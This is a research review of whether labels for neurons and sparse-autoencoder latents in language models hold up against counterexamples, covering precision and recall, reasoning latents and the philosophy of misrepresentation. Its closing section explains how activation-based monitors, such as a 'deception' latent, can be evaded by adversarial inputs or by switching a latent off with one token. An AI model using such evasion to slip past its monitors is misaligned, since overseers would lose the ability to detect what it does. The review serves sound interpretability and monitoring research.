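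To find out how common this is, they ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from a neuron, a random direction or random sampling. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

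Bolukbasi and colleagues also found patterns in 82% of the sets of top ten sentences for random directions. Nobody would expect a random direction to stand for a concept, so a readable pattern in such a set is weak evidence that a neuron stands for one. They trace the patterns mainly to the layout of BERT's activations. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and similar.

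Some directions had a more consistent meaning. Within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation increased in 23–30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, though that is still far more than expected by chance.

A label can be right about a neuron's strongest activations even when different collections of sentences show conflicting patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections and found that the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. A label based on the collection with the stronger activations could then be right about high activations but wrong about moderate ones.

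They advise testing a label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does something similar by using the Pile, which combines many kinds of text. The top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of it. This reduces the problem, but the strongest examples in a mixed corpus could still come mostly from one kind of text.

### Testing a label in both directions

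Using more datasets mainly helps find false positives. Huang and colleagues tested for false positives and false negatives separately. To find false negatives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a label and put each into a sentence. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 decide whether the activating text from their corpus search fit the label. When they checked the sentences by hand, over 95% were valid.

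About half of the text that activated a neuron fit its label (a precision of 0.50), and neurons activated on 64% of the text that did fit (a recall of 0.64). Huang and colleagues use these two names the other way round, calling the 0.64 precision and the 0.50 recall. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, is the same either way:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.64}{0.50 + 0.64} = 0.56.$$

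Randomly paired neurons and labels scored 0, so the labels contain real information. But they are often wrong about simple sentences. A neuron labelled "color-related words" activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta", and a neuron for four-digit years activated on 1959 but not on 2003.

The scores that OpenAI's method had given the labels had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so they did not help identify the better labels. However, all 300 labels had scored at least 0.8, and correlations over such a narrow range are usually weak. The test also counted any value above zero as activation. A higher threshold would probably remove some false positives and add false negatives.

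Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. For example, they ran GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" but replaced some neurons' activations with their activations on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept had far more effect. The model therefore did use some neurons for these concepts, but choosing neurons by label was a poor way to find them.

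Vague labels are hard to test. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". For example, if a neuron labelled "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't activate on "lasagna", it is unclear whether the label is wrong.

### Latents selected for reasoning

Models that solve problems step by step often write words such as "wait" and phrases such as "first, I need to", which makes their reasoning hard to separate from its style. Ma and Liang tested whether latents that activate more on reasoning text respond to the reasoning or only to such wording.

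They took reasoning text from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, and ordinary text from the Pile. For each latent, they recorded the highest activation in every 64-token excerpt. They calculated Cohen's $d$, which is the average of these values for reasoning text minus the average for ordinary text, divided by the standard deviation. For each of the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 latents with the highest $d$.

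The results depended heavily on the dataset, as they had for BERT. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 latents that best detected reasoning in the mathematics problems were also among the 100 best for the general questions.

Ma and Liang next found the tokens that most activated each latent in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary excerpts, usually three tokens per excerpt. They tried eight ways of doing this, including adding single tokens at the start and inserting two- or three-token phrases, and classified each latent by the method with the largest effect:

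| Effect of inserted tokens | Cohen's $d$ | Share of latents in the main combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% |

The first three rows together account for 45% to 90% of latents, depending on the combination. Eight more combinations, with other models or other ways of ranking latents, widen the range to 43–96%. But these totals include small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random excerpt with inserted tokens activates the latent more than a random excerpt without them only 56% of the time. Large effects are much better evidence that a latent responds to wording, but only 1–8% of latents in the two Gemma 2 models had them.

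In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 for real reasoning text.

### Why a sparse code favors a stable cue

Ma and Liang's theorem gives one reason why SAEs might produce such latents. They describe the activations for a piece of reasoning text as

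$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is a direction for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. The varied part is random and spreads evenly over $n$ other directions, all at right angles. A sparse code $z$ then minimizes

$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where the columns of $W$ are these directions. The first term penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes every bit of activation. The best solution reduces the size of each component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

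Suppose $a = b = 1$, so that the cue and the varied part have the same energy (average squared length), and $\lambda = 0.4$. Every component then loses 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its energy, however many directions the varied part uses. The varied part has the same total energy at every $n$, but each component becomes smaller as $n$ grows:

| Directions in the varied part | Typical size of a component | Energy that the code keeps |
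|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

The theorem puts an upper limit on the energy $E$ that the varied part keeps on average:

$$E \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

With 100 directions, $u$ is 2 and the limit is about 5%. Ma and Liang prove a similar result for TopK codes, which can keep only a few of the many small components.

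The stable direction doesn't have to represent a word. If a model had one internal signal that was always present when it reasoned, a sparse code would preserve that signal just as well. The theorem assumes that the rest of the reasoning has no such common direction, and the dispute is over whether this is true of real models. Ma and Liang present the theorem as a simplified motivation for their experiments and don't claim that it describes how SAEs train.

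### Texts that separate reasoning from its wording

Inserted tokens had a negligible effect on 364 of the latents selected in the main combinations. Ma and Liang tested up to 20 of these latents per combination, 248 in total, with counterexamples written by the language model Gemini 3 Pro. They gave Gemini each latent's top tokens and the excerpts that activated it most strongly, and Gemini generated a hypothesis about what the latent detects. It then wrote five texts that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases meant to keep the reasoning of the excerpts but change the wording.

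A text without reasoning counted as a valid false positive if it activated the latent above $0.5m$, where $m$ is the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning excerpts. A paraphrase counted as a valid false negative if its activation stayed below $0.05m$. The process stopped after three valid examples of each kind or after ten rounds, and Gemini then classified the latent using all the evidence.

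None of the 248 latents, and none of the 126 tested in the other eight combinations, met the criteria for a reasoning feature. One latent in Gemma 3 4B responded to words such as "separately" and "individually". It activated on "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately" but not on a reworded calculation of the time between 10:30 and noon. Another activated on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", even in a passage where the narrator needed to catch their breath after running from the subway.

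These texts are much harder to dismiss than the output of GCG, because a person could easily write them. They also activate the latent to at least half the maximum it reaches on reasoning text, which is more than weak background activation. But an adversary chose them, so although they show that a latent can activate without reasoning, they don't show how often it does so in ordinary text.

### Whether the criteria are too strict

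Ma and Liang require a reasoning feature to activate reliably on reasoning, ignore phrases that merely accompany it, and remain stable under paraphrase. Many useful latents might fail such a test. A latent that misses 10% of valid paraphrases has what most people would consider good recall. But if its misses are independent, ten rounds of five paraphrases have an 89% chance of producing at least three false negatives, so it would usually fail this part of the test if the search ran long enough.

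Most searches were much shorter, however. Where Ma and Liang report the number of rounds, 75% of latents needed at most two. A latent with 90% recall would have only a 7% chance of producing three false negatives among its first ten paraphrases. The short searches are therefore better evidence against the label than the mere existence of counterexamples. But Gemini wrote the paraphrases to avoid activating the latent, so they would fail to activate it more often than typical paraphrases would.

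It is also debatable whether each text has the right content. One supposed false positive describes somebody looking for pre-drilled holes to work out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf, which is simple reasoning about a physical object. Among the paraphrases, one about dividing four bananas between two friends keeps the calculation, but another reduces a line of thought to a plain statement that context helps AI systems interpret users, and it may fail to activate the latent because the reasoning is gone. Blind human ratings, like those Tian and colleagues collected for their texts, would help separate the good counterexamples from the doubtful ones.

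Ma and Liang do not report a control that applies the same process to a latent with an accepted label, so it is hard to know whether the test is demanding or impossible to pass. A latent for the word "Wednesday" could pass easily, because no paraphrase can remove the word and keep the concept. A better control would be a latent with a broad label about meaning, such as "apologies" or "legal disputes", because people can express these concepts in many ways. If several such latents passed, the failure of every reasoning candidate would be much more informative.

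The candidates may also have been poor detectors from the start. In one case, Ma and Liang ranked latents by AUROC instead of Cohen's $d$, and the top 100 averaged only 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Even without a counterexample, the label "reasoning" would fit only loosely on a latent that separates reasoning from ordinary text so weakly.

Ma and Liang limit their conclusion to single latents chosen for a difference in activation. They don't rule out latents that respond to both wording and reasoning, or reasoning spread over many latents. They also amplified three of the latents in Gemma 3 12B to see if the model would reason better, but its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 38% to between 14% and 33%. They don't treat this as a reliable test of what a latent represents, since simple changes in wording can also affect a model's scores.

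### Improving labels with counterexamples

Finding where a label fails can help improve it. Suppose a latent labelled "sports results" activates only on football results. Most random excerpts that leave the latent inactive are about other subjects, so they don't help choose between "sports results" and "football results". A tennis result that leaves it inactive is a near miss that shows "sports results" is too broad.

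Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for such near misses by choosing inactive sentences that are similar to activating ones. Using these harder tests, they found that existing labelling methods tend to produce labels that are too broad. They also divide a label into components and revise it step by step by searching a tree of alternatives. Separate components suit a feature that responds to several unrelated things, since one phrase general enough to cover them all would also cover much that doesn't activate it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, start with several possible labels for a latent, design experiments to test them, and likewise revise them based on the results.

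*SAEExplainer* uses a model's failed labels to train it to write better ones. The model takes a latent's direction as input and first learns from existing labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE latents. It then proposes several labels for each new latent. Another language model writes texts from each label, and the label's score is the latent's highest activation on those texts. Training teaches the model to prefer the best label over one that sounds plausible but scores clearly lower. After one round, the improved model proposes new labels for a second round.

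One latent in Gemma 2 9B had a label about programming and web development, but a text about HTML written from that label didn't activate it at all. The trained model's label mentioned the programming language Dart, and a text written from it reached 135.5, compared with a previous maximum of 80.6. The same approach improved labels in two layers of each of three models. These are the scores, out of 100, for how well labels lead to text that activates the latent:

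| Model and layer | Default Neuronpedia labels | Neuronpedia labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *SAEExplainer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer tested | 21.0 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second layer tested | 27.8 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer tested | 33.9 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer tested | 27.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer tested | 37.6 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
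| Gemma 2 27B, second layer tested | 16.2 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

Much of the improvement over the default labels comes from using a stronger model to write the new ones. The training rewards only the most activating text, so it does little to discourage labels that are too narrow. If a latent activates on both Dart and Swift code, a label that mentions only Dart can earn the full reward. Near misses penalize labels that are too broad, but finding a label that is too narrow requires text that activates the latent and doesn't fit the label.

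The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with an open model would cost about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. With that many labels, people can check only a small sample of the counterexamples.

### What latents miss

Even a perfectly labelled latent may be unreliable, because it can miss much of its concept. Tian and colleagues measured recall without written labels so that a bad label couldn't be mistaken for a bad latent. In early trials, giving the text-writing model an automatically generated label as well as the excerpts made its texts less likely to activate the latent. They attribute this to overly general labels.

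Recall correlated only weakly with interpretability scores (0.24) and hardly at all with a latent's frequency (−0.06). Average recall also fell as SAEs became wider, both in large SAEs with up to a million latents and across seven types of smaller ones.

Absorption may explain part of that decline, since a wider SAE has more narrow latents that can take over from general ones. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this with a latent for words that start with S, which loses "short", "small" and "sound" to narrower latents and so has a recall of 70% on ten such words. The SAE as a whole still represents all ten, but someone who monitors only the general latent would miss those three.

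Tian and colleagues excluded latents from their recall measurements if they activated too rarely to provide 15 examples, or if they often stopped activating when the text around an example was shortened. This removed 51% of latents in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. The remaining latents may be simpler than average, so typical recall could be lower than the published figures. The comparison between SAE widths is also less certain, because the filter removed a different share at each width.

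*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines the whole set of active latents instead of one at a time. When a text's meaning was changed in controlled ways, the amount of change in the set didn't match how much people would see the concepts change. Missing latents could cause this, but latents that activate without their concepts would have a similar effect.

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a real model's latents should represent. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) therefore generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It matches each latent to the most similar known feature and calculates precision and recall without a label or a judge. This measures how often an SAE's own errors cause false positives and false negatives under controlled conditions, though real language may not be built from features as distinct as these.

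## What a counterexample refutes about a label

Someone who labels a latent "magnets" could mean several things, such as only that it mostly activates on passages about magnets in one collection of text, or that the model uses it to represent magnets. A gibberish prompt that activates the latent without mentioning magnets refutes some of these claims but is irrelevant to others.

| Claim | Meaning for the label "magnets" | What would refute it | Does one optimized false positive refute it? |
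|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking on a named distribution | In this corpus, the latent activates on most text about magnets and on little else | A random sample from the corpus with too many errors | No |
| Tracking on every input | The latent activates on all text about magnets and on nothing else | Any false positive or false negative | Yes |
| Cause | The latent activates because the text is about magnets | Adding or removing magnets, with the rest of the text unchanged, makes no difference | No, but it may point to another cause |
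| Effect on output | The active latent makes the model more likely to write about magnets | Changing the activation has no such effect | No |
| Representation | The latent stands for magnets, so activating without them is a mistake | Depends on the theory of representation | Depends on the theory |

Even the modest claim about one corpus has two versions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points and shows that finding a latent for a concept and finding a concept for a latent can give different answers. Suppose a corpus has 300 texts about metal, 100 of them about magnets. A latent activates on 270 of the metal texts, including 90 of those about magnets, and on 10 other texts. If every other latent misses most of the magnet texts, someone looking for a magnet latent will choose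 this one. But only 90 of the 280 texts that activate it are about magnets, so someone who starts from the latent will label it "metal".

### One false positive and a thousand activations

In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 excerpts, 1,000 are about magnets. A latent activates on 1,000 excerpts, 950 of which are about magnets, so its precision and recall are both 95%. A researcher then finds a gibberish prompt that activates the latent without mentioning magnets.

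The precision on the corpus is still 95%, because the prompt isn't in the corpus. Even if the researcher added it to the count, the precision would only fall to 950/1,001, or 94.9%. The prompt refutes the claim that only text about magnets activates the latent, but so did the 50 errors in the corpus. The prompt adds something new if it breaks a rule that the corpus supported. For example, if those 50 errors all had activations below 5, it would have been reasonable to think that any text with an activation above 5 is about magnets. A gibberish prompt with an activation of 12 would refute that.

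The figure of 95% also depends on how common the concept is. If the latent keeps the same error rates but text about magnets becomes rarer, the false positives stay at about 50 while the correct activations disappear:

| Excerpts about magnets per 100,000 | Correct activations | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 50 | 65% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |

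A label can lose most of its precision without anyone attacking the latent, just because a researcher measured that precision on one kind of text and then used the label on another.

An attacker can do more damage. Suppose a company uses the latent to flag messages for review, and the original 1,000 activations are a day's alerts. If an attacker sends 9,000 variations of the gibberish prompt, the reviewers get 10,000 alerts, of which 950 are correct, so precision falls to 9.5%. How much a single optimized false positive matters therefore depends largely on who chooses the inputs.

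### Causes and effects

A false positive proves that the concept isn't necessary for activation. It leaves open whether the concept is sufficient, and whether it is what activates the latent in ordinary text. Suppose a search finds that the word "polarity" activates the "magnets" latent in a text about politics. That word also occurs in many texts about magnets, so it may have been responsible for those activations all along. To find out, a researcher has to vary the word and the subject separately. These are made-up results for two latents:

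| Text | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| About magnets, with "polarity" | 10 | 10 |
| About politics, with "polarity" | 9 | 9 |
| About magnets, without "polarity" | 1 | 9 |
| About politics, without "polarity" | 0 | 0 |

Latent A responds only to the word, so "magnets" is a poor explanation of why it activates. Latent B responds to either the word or the topic of magnets, so magnets do cause it to activate. A text that contains the word but isn't about magnets is a false positive for both latents. Only texts about magnets that don't contain the word distinguish the two, and a search for high activation doesn't favor such texts.

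A latent's effect on the output is a separate question. Researchers usually test it by steering, which means raising or lowering the activation while the model writes and checking how the text changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents an early result by Goel, Kauvar and Turner that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. Those connections are part of the network's weights, so they stay the same whatever activates the feature. A latent could therefore activate on many kinds of gibberish and still reliably push the model towards writing about magnets. It could also detect magnets perfectly and have no effect on the output.

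An optimized false positive can even support a claim about output. If the gibberish prompt leads the model to write about magnets, and switching the latent off stops this, then the label describes the model's response well even though it is wrong about the prompt.

### The defence that the input is unnatural

People who rely on a label can often fairly reply that it was only meant to cover ordinary text, which doesn't include gibberish like this. A kitchen thermometer that works from 0 to 100 degrees isn't defective because it fails in a furnace. Geirhos and colleagues judge visualizations by how well they explain the processing of natural images. By that standard, the donut likewise counts against the visualization rather than the label "feather".

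However, the thermometer's range is printed on it before anyone uses it. Labels seldom have a stated range, and without one this defence can excuse any failure. If a latent labelled "days of the week" activates on the name of a city, someone can say the label was only for text about dates. If it then misses "Thursday" in a calendar, they can say calendars aren't normal prose. After enough of these exceptions, the label has no errors left, but only because each error has been excluded.

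Naming the distribution beforehand avoids this problem. For example, the label might claim that in 64-token excerpts drawn at random from English Wikipedia, at least 90% of those that activate this latent above 2 are about magnets. A fresh sample of excerpts can refute that claim, though an optimized prompt can't, and whoever wrote the label can't then object that Wikipedia is unusual. The claim also has to include the threshold and the error rate, because changing either afterwards would save the label from refutation just as easily as changing the distribution.

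"Natural" is a poor name for a distribution because the text that real people send to language models includes code, mixed languages, scanning errors and pasted fragments, some of which look much like the output of a search. Real inputs also include jailbreak prompts, some of which people built with this kind of search. It seems better to say which collection of inputs the label covers than to argue about whether a particular input is natural.

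A definition can also determine in advance what counts as a counterexample. Ma and Liang require that a reasoning feature not activate on the phrases of reasoning alone, so an edited text that has only those phrases and still activates the feature is a fair counterexample to their label, however unusual the text is.

### Repairing a label

Researchers can narrow a label instead of keeping it unchanged or discarding it. A false negative often means that the label should be narrower, as with the "sports results" latent that activates only on football. A false positive can also justify a narrower label when it shows that the latent responds to a surface cue. Latent A, for example, should be labelled "the word 'polarity'".

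Latent B needs a disjunctive label, "magnets or the word 'polarity'". The best-known candidate for such a label is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If Cammarata is right that most such mixtures aren't arbitrary, researchers who study the neuron further might be able to replace "cat faces or car fronts" with one broader concept.

A disjunctive label can become another way of excusing every failure. Someone could add each new counterexample to the label and end up with "magnets, or any of these 50 prompts", which covers those 50 prompts but doesn't help predict whether the feature will activate on a new one. An addition to the label is useful only if it predicts activations that nobody has measured yet.

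The remaining repair is to use the strength of the activation. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, point out that a latent may respond to several concepts but at clearly different levels. They measured how well these levels separate. With $f_i$ for the distribution of a latent's activations on concept $i$, $M$ for the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ for entropy (how spread out a distribution is), the separability score is

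$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

It is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The averages for neurons of Gemma 2 2B and for two of its SAEs were:

| Dataset | Neurons | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Encyclopedia categories (14 classes) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
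| Emotions (6 classes) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |

The SAEs' advantage may come partly from the scoring. Fereidouni and colleagues give a latent the full score of 1 if all its activations come from a single concept, which is easier for a rarely active latent than for a neuron that is nearly always active.

Separate activation levels can help distinguish two concepts that activate the same latent. Suppose, for example, that a latent's activations follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5, centered at 40 for business news and 60 for sports news. An activation of 55 is then about 55 times as likely for a sports text as for a business text. If the two kinds of text are equally common, a text with that activation has a 98% chance of being sports news, and the natural cutoff between the two labels is 50. But if business texts are 100 times as common, the chance falls to 35% and the cutoff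 rises to about 56. Fereidouni and colleagues assume equally common concepts in their calculation, so anyone who reuses a threshold from such data should first check how common the concepts are in the text they want to label.

Activation levels also matter for the output. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept from each model while keeping the others. When they reduced each activation according to the probability that it came from the unwanted concept, removal was more selective with SAE latents than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the relevant latents off completely, it was more selective than with neurons in only 19 of 40, presumably because that also removed whatever else the latents contributed.

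*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) also supports high thresholds, finding that the most reliable signals of a concept lie in the upper tail of the activations. With SAE latents on text, detecting concepts from that tail worked better than other ways of combining activations, and on images it worked about as well. But a high threshold lowers recall, and it doesn't filter out an optimized prompt that activates the latent more strongly than any natural example.

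An upper limit could help with such prompts. Fereidouni and colleagues do not change an activation that is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's average, because they have too little data that far out to say where the activation came from. For the made-up sports latent, that range runs from 47.5 to 72.5. A label restricted to the range would make no prediction about a prompt that reaches 90, and an activation that high would itself be a warning. But this protects only against searches that maximize activation, since someone who knew about the limit could stop the search at 60.

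### Misrepresentation

Interpretability researchers who label a feature often mean that it represents the concept, not just that it correlates with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that explaining a network in terms of features treats them as representations. Representations can be wrong, so a false positive may not refute the label. A person who mistakes a fox for a cat at dusk still has the concept of a cat. Similarly, a latent labelled "magnets" that activates on gibberish may be representing magnets mistakenly.

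Philosophers have tried for decades to say what would make this a mistake. The simplest theory is that a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives an example in which Joan sees a small fox and forms a belief that cats usually cause. Since a fox caused the belief, the theory implies that it means "a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan right. The same reasoning makes every apparent error part of the meaning. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It applies to labels too, because we could always say that the latent means "magnets or gibberish of this kind" and was correct.

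Fred Dretske's solution is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his terms, a state indicates something only if that thing is there, so it can't indicate wrongly. But it can have the function of indicating something and fail to perform it, just as a damaged gland can fail to produce a hormone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that a less strict notion of information might allow a more direct link with representation.

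That leaves the problem of deciding what the function is. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Usually this is a fly, but suppose it is a pellet. Whether the frog's detector has made a mistake depends on what the detector is for:

| Philosopher | What the detector represents | Is the pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Manolo Martínez | A fly | Yes |
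| Karen Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Jerry Fodor, as a critic | Its function doesn't settle this | No definite answer |

Millikan works out what the signal means from the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system feeds the frog only if the signal coincides with food, so the signal means food. Neander works it out from what the visual system can respond to. The visual system can't sense whether an object is nutritious, so evolution can't have selected it for sensing that. On Neander's theory the detector can still be wrong, for instance when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand. Fodor objects that if flies and small, dark, moving things always occur together, a detector for one is as useful to the frog as a detector for the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett and others accept that there is no definite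 answer about what the signal means and see no harm in that.

Networks have no evolutionary history, but training could play a similar role. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on Nicholas Shea's view that functions can come from learning and design as well as from natural selection. They apply it to the claim, based on the similar geometry of their activations, that large models increasingly represent the same underlying reality. They argue that similar geometry can't show why an activation represents one thing rather than another, or how it could be wrong, and recommend studying what the rest of the network does with the activation. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also uses ideas about function, to explain how a state of an AI system could apply a property to an object.

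The two readings of the frog disagree about whether a feature that activates on gibberish is mislabelled. Millikan's approach suggests that the feature's content depends on how later layers use it. If they use it to predict text about magnets, the label is right and the activation on gibberish is an error. On Neander's approach, the content depends on what training made the feature sensitive to, which could be a handful of tokens that usually occur in text about magnets. If the gibberish contains those tokens, the activation is correct and the label is wrong.

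SAE latents fit both approaches badly. The language model was trained without the SAE, and the SAE was trained to reconstruct activations from few latents. If training gave a latent any function, it was to help with that reconstruction, which isn't the same as detecting magnets. The case that a direction represents something is stronger when later layers have been shown to use it.

Some philosophers think that a representation must be capable of error. In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three conditions: "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) likewise argues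 that a representation must be able to occur without the thing it represents, and illustrates this with a small neural network. On such views, a feature that could never produce a false positive wouldn't represent anything. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing.

Misrepresentation helps to explain a network's behavior when it leads to a wrong answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that checks whether two inputs are the same, such as whether two faces have the same expression. The network is nearly always right, but it treats one pair of different inputs as the same and gives the wrong output. Saying that part of the network misrepresented the pair helps to explain that error. An optimized false positive can also cause an error of this kind. When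 Sabour and colleagues gave an image of a car the internal activations of a dog image, the network usually classified it as a dog, as expected if those activations represent dogs. But if a "magnets" latent activates on gibberish and the model's output has nothing to do with magnets, there is no such error to explain, and calling the activation a misrepresentation adds nothing to calling it a false positive.

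According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the philosophical problem of indeterminacy that Fodor raised still has no satisfactory solution. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan writes that no existing theory based on information or function can single out contents as precise as those we assume mental representations have. Feature labels are also precise, so this doubt applies to them too. A researcher can still test what a feature tracks, what activates it and what it affects without first settling what it represents.

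### Curve detectors

"Curve detector", applied to certain units in Inception-V1, is one of the best-supported labels in interpretability. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread: Circuits*, studied these units with several methods whose results could have conflicted. They looked at optimized images and at photographs from across the range of activations, not only the highest. They drew artificial curves and varied the angle and the bend. They also examined the weights that connect each unit to the layer before it, and how later units use its activation.

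These methods test different claims. Photographs show whether the unit tracks curves in a dataset. Artificial curve images contain little else, so they are a good test of whether the curve itself causes the unit to activate. Connections to later units help show what the unit contributes to the network.

The weights are especially useful because they don't depend on a choice of test images. Suppose a unit takes input from ten line detectors. Five of them match successive pieces of one curve and each have a weight of +2. The other five match lines at wrong angles and each have a weight of −1. A clean curve activates the first five at 1 and gives the unit an activation of 10. An image that activates all ten at 1 gives it only $10 - 5 = 5$. A straight line might activate two of the matching detectors and three of the others, giving $4 - 3 = 1$. These weights show that the unit responds most strongly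 to a curve, and the calculation holds for optimized images as much as for photographs.

But it holds only in terms of line detectors. If some fine speckle activated the five matching detectors without containing any lines, the unit would reach 10 without a curve, and a researcher couldn't tell this from the unit's own weights. To exclude such an image, the researcher would have to trace the weights back to the pixels, which is feasible for a few early layers and much harder for a latent deep inside a language model. So even this label could have a strong optimized false positive. The label is still trustworthy because such an image would leave most of the evidence intact: curves would still activate the unit, the weights would still explain why, and later units would still use it to build larger shapes. By contrast, the optimized image was the only evidence for the penguin label that Bareeva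 and colleagues planted in an altered network.

### Exploring a network and monitoring it

How good a label has to be depends on its use. A researcher exploring a network might use the label "magnets" to pick 20 latents out of a million for experiments. If the label is wrong for half of them, the researcher loses an afternoon. An optimized false positive may even help by suggesting what to test next. In the study by Cardoso and colleagues, raters mostly recognized the expected pattern in the most strongly activating prompts, which is encouraging for this kind of use.

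A monitor relies on a latent's label instead of an experiment. When a latent called "deception" crosses a threshold, the system raises an alarm or blocks an answer without anyone checking what the activation meant. The inputs also come from other people, some of whom may want the monitor to fail. False negatives are more useful to them than false alarms, because a missed case goes unseen while a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. Li and colleagues found that switching a chosen latent off with one token was the easiest of their attacks. A monitor's precision on a corpus is almost no evidence of how well it would withstand such an attack.

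Anthropic has strong reasons to want monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of the models' thinking now happens outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only text will miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into words, but according to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

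Such tools write a new description each time instead of looking up a fixed label, so counterexamples to latent labels don't directly apply to them. The tools can still describe something that isn't there or miss something important to the description, and performing well on ordinary conversations wouldn't rule out either error on an input designed to cause it.

When a monitor faces attackers, its label has to hold on the inputs they can find, so a counterexample can't be dismissed because the input is unnatural. Developers then have to replace precision on a random sample with a different measurement, such as how often a search with a fixed budget succeeds. For instance, a developer might report that trying 10,000 edits per message hid the concept from the monitor in 3 of 200 harmful messages. That figure would hold only for the kind of search the developer tried, and a better search could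 raise it.
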